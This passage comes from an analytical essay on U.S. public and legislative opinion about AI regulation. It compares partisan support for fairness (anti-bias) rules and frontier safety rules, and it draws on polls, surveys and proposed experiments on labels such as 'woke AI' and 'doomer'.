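The survey contains one result about how legislators' opinions fit together, from a principal component analysis of the 91 legislators who answered all 12 key questions. This method finds the few underlying divisions that account for most of the differences in people's answers. The largest division, between enthusiasm for innovation and concern for ethics and regulation, accounted for 54 percent of the variation and had little to do with party. Party was linked to the second division, which accounted for 21 percent.

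In early 2022, legislators' party did not reliably predict their position in the main disagreement about AI. But the questions grouped fairness with other "social and ethical risks" and did not cover catastrophes, so the answers can't show whether legislators saw fairness rules and safety rules as separate.

### Fairness and safety as qualities of a chatbot

*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) bears more directly on whether Republicans reject fairness aims while accepting safety ones. It reports a March 2024 survey of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about AI moderation, the deliberate adjustment of what AI systems produce. The American interviews took place from March 1 to 6, soon after the uproar over Gemini's pictures.

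Respondents rated how important four qualities were when they chose an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very):

- accurate and reliable information;
- safety, meaning measures against "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content";
- efforts to reduce bias, "ensuring fairness and equity" across groups of people;
- the promotion of positive social values and "an aspirational view of society".

The last item comes closest to what critics mean by a woke chatbot. The item on bias is closer to the aim of a fairness rule, and it includes the word "equity", which the Trump administration later removed from federal policy.

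Across both countries, supporters of the Democrats and of Germany's Greens rated all four qualities higher than other respondents did. The American results on their own look different:

| Quality | Average rating | Democrats compared with everyone else | Each step toward "conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | +0.04 | −0.05* |
| Safety | 5.65 | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | +0.05 | −0.11* |
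| Aspirational values | 4.55 | +0.26* | +0.02 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant estimate. Ideology runs from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), and each estimate holds the other factors constant, including age, gender and support for free speech. The party column therefore compares people with the same ideology, which leaves out much of the overall difference between the parties.

A more realistic comparison is between a Democrat at 2 on the ideology scale and a non-Democrat at 6. The model predicts that the Democrat will rate the reduction of bias 0.49 points higher (0.05 plus four steps of 0.11) and safety 0.32 points higher (0.16 plus four steps of 0.04). Both gaps are small on a seven-point scale. The gaps between women and men were larger, with women rating the reduction of bias 0.53 points higher and safety 0.69 points higher.

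Conservatives cared somewhat less about bias than liberals did, and there was no clear ideological difference on safety. That is the direction one would expect if voters saw "woke AI" and safety as separate subjects. But the uncertainty ranges of the two ideology estimates overlap, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether the estimates differ. They also grouped Republicans with independents, which may have made the party gaps look smaller.

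The study measured what people want from a product, not which laws they support, and its safety item was more about harmful content than loss of control over a model. Most respondents wanted both accuracy and less bias. Under the FTC's 2026 theory, those two goals conflict because reducing bias makes a model less accurate.

### Polls on particular rules

The clearest figures on opinion about actual rules come from two advocacy groups. One of them, the Leadership Conference, is a civil rights coalition that supports fairness rules. It surveyed 1,000 adults online from May 13 to 20, 2026, with extra respondents from four minority groups, and asked about AI that helps decide on jobs, loans and housing. It found that 72 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted companies to prove that such systems do not discriminate by race, gender or disability. It also found that 62 percent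 of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats wanted the systems tested for racial and gender bias before use.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asked about a frontier rule a few weeks later. A "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release had the support of 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

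A third poll, which began a week after Trump signed his order against "woke AI", combined the subjects. From July 30 to August 7, 2025, University of Maryland researchers briefed 1,202 adults on several proposals and showed them arguments for and against each. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats favored a government test for AI that makes important decisions about people. The test would check for violations of regulations, biased decisions and security flaws.

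| Poll | Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Leadership Conference, May 2026 | Companies must prove their AI does not discriminate | 81% | 72% | 9 |
| Same | Tests for racial and gender bias before use | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Same | Government prevents uses that discriminate by income, race or gender | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Formal review of the most advanced models | 76% | 64% | 12 |
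| Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025 | Government test for violations, bias and security flaws | 81% | 84% | −3 |

The partisan gap in support for the frontier proposal falls in the middle of the range for the fairness proposals. If Republican voters saw fairness rules as "woke" and frontier rules as sensible security measures, the gap should be much wider for fairness rules. Most Republicans support both kinds, so neither label seems to have turned the party's voters against the rules it describes.

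Small differences between the rows mean little, because chance alone could move a gap by about six points in either direction if each party made up about a third of a sample of 1,000. How strongly voters feel may matter more to a legislator who is counting votes. Sixty-three percent of Democrats but 43 percent of Republicans "strongly" favored making companies prove that their AI does not discriminate.

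People can also interpret the word "bias" differently. The Leadership Conference's question about testing named race and gender, but the Maryland question in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mentions only "biased decisions". A Republican who thinks that chatbots are prejudiced against conservatives could support that test to get rid of "woke AI".

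### Opinion on "AI regulation" in general

Partisan gaps are wider on some questions about AI regulation in general and narrower on others, depending on whom respondents are judging. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 citizens from February 17 to March 20, 2026. In it, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points.

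Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18. Asked whether regulation should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose protection, a gap of only 6 points.

Attitudes to Trump may explain much of the difference between the Annenberg and Fox results, because the Annenberg question gave Republicans a chance to criticize a government he was running, while the Fox question did not mention the government's record. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well (The Washington Times, 2026). In the Maryland surveys, support for government tests also shifted after the presidency changed hands, rising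 from 76 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025 among Republicans and falling from 88 to 81 percent among Democrats. This is a kind of partisan coding, but it concerns who regulates AI more than what the rules require.

Support for AI regulation can also fall when poll questions become more specific. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) summarizes another AI Policy Institute report, in which 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans backed guardrails in general. Support for formal review of advanced models was lower, at 76 percent among Democrats and 64 percent among Republicans. Citing the general figure as a mandate for a particular bill would therefore overstate Republican support for it.

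Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters, from April 3 to 7, 2026, to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. Most chose stricter rules. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted the rules than did not. The risk of falling behind China was the main argument Trump, Cruz and Sacks had used against regulation, and it did not persuade most voters even when the pollster put it to them directly.

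People use "doomer" to ridicule a fear that many Republicans also share. In an academic poll described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 53 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats said they believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. That belief is vaguer than expecting extinction, but politicians who mock it are dismissing a view that about half of their own voters hold.

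### Which party, and which company

Voters do not clearly trust either party more on AI regulation. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In both parties, 22 percent said Harris would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

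When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51 percent of voters chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats on AI and 25 percent trusted the Republicans, while most people trusted neither or didn't know. The two results suggest that many voters have no firm view but will name a party if a pollster presses them.

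Several technology companies' reputations have become more partisan. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) compared Republicans' and Democrats' scores in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also grew. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

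Anthropic's score among Republican voters should have been much lower if they had accepted the White House's account of it as a left-wing company selling fear. But the poll ranks only well-known companies, which the pollsters began identifying by asking 6,226 Americans in December which companies came to mind (Axios, 2026). People who know Anthropic's name may still know nothing about its position on SB 53. The scores do show that the public could see one AI company as more Republican without seeing its rival as Democratic.

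### Experiments on messages and candidates

Polls can't separate the effect of a label from the opinions people already held, but an experiment can do so by showing different labels to randomly chosen groups. No known experiment has compared "woke AI" with "doomer", or either label with a neutral description of the same rule. Three studies address closely related questions.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people, mostly in five Republican states and Michigan. It was conducted for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. Each respondent was told about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one of three positions on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. None of the positions was a fairness rule or a frontier safety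 rule. Trump and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana reacted strongly against one.

Respondents also read quotations without the speakers' names. One from Marc Andreessen, a direct answer to the doomers, described AI as "far from a risk that we should fear" and its spread as a moral obligation; 32 percent of voters agreed and 31 percent disagreed. A quotation from David Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies could win did better, with 35 percent agreeing and 21 percent disagreeing. Because the speakers were anonymous, respondents judged the arguments without the party loyalty that a name would have added.

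In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, to choose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices across the seven countries combined, though it could still have made one among Americans. The proposals had no party or hostile label attached, so the result describes opinion before a political fight begins.

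The third study, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026), is a trial registered in August. It randomly assigns 600 to 800 people to think about their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. They then divide $100 among four organizations and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The trial does not vary the label on a rule or the party that endorses it. But if thinking about cultural identity changed people's views on discrimination and not on national security, that would suggest fairness is easier than national security to turn into a cultural dispute.

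### What merging among voters would look like

Party percentages cannot show whether voters have merged the two kinds of rule, because they don't show whether the same people support both. Suppose that 62 percent of Republicans support bias tests and 64 percent support the review of frontier models, as the two advocacy polls found. The overlap could still be almost anything:

| Republicans who support both rules | Correlation between the two opinions | What it would mean |
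|---|---|---|
| 26% | −0.59 | As few people as possible support both |
| 40% | 0 | Knowing someone's view of one rule is no help in guessing the other |
| 62% | 0.96 | Everyone who supports bias tests also supports frontier reviews |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two opinions always go together. To measure the correlation, a pollster has to ask the same people about both kinds of rule in separate questions, which few polls do. The Maryland question combined bias and security in a single proposal, and the two advocacy groups surveyed different people.

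Even a high correlation between support for bias audits and support for catastrophe reports would not show that voters see them as one issue, because some people approve of nearly anything that sounds protective. The Maryland results show how easily people agree. At least 59 percent of respondents found each argument against the tests and audits convincing, and at least 77 percent found each argument in favor convincing, so at least 36 percent must have found arguments on both sides convincing. Other people like regulation in general, and would support both audits and reports for the same reason they support food inspections.

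A better measure would therefore include a rule unrelated to AI, such as food inspections. The labels would probably have merged if Republicans' views on bias audits and catastrophe reports were more closely correlated with each other than with their views on food inspections, and if that difference grew over time. The difference should also be largest among people who follow politics closely, since they are the ones who hear the labels.

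Most voters probably don't hear the labels "woke AI" and "doomerism". Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* listed common ways voters described AI in their own words, which included "helpful", "a bad idea" and "dangerous" but not political bias. By November 2026 more than half of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centers an important factor, but they may not have been concerned about the details of regulation.

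Agreement between the parties can also come partly from how pollsters choose their questions. Before the election, Maryland's researchers surveyed about 39,500 people in competitive states and districts. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported strong backing there for a federal AI agency and government-designed safety tests. But the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the researchers had picked policies that both parties' voters already supported in earlier surveys. The results show that agreement on those policies extends to competitive districts, but they don't establish agreement on every AI rule.

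An experiment could test whether each label affects support for both kinds of rule. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents that critics call bias audits "woke AI", then ask all respondents whether they support the audits and reports on catastrophic risks. If the label reduced Republicans' support for both, its effect would have spread from fairness rules to safety rules. A second experiment could tell half the respondents that critics call the reports "doomer" and measure whether support for the audits changes.

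Such a study would need to be large. With 800 participants, Wang's trial can reliably detect a difference between two identity groups' reactions only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, which is a big effect for a few minutes of reflection. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people, or 3,200.
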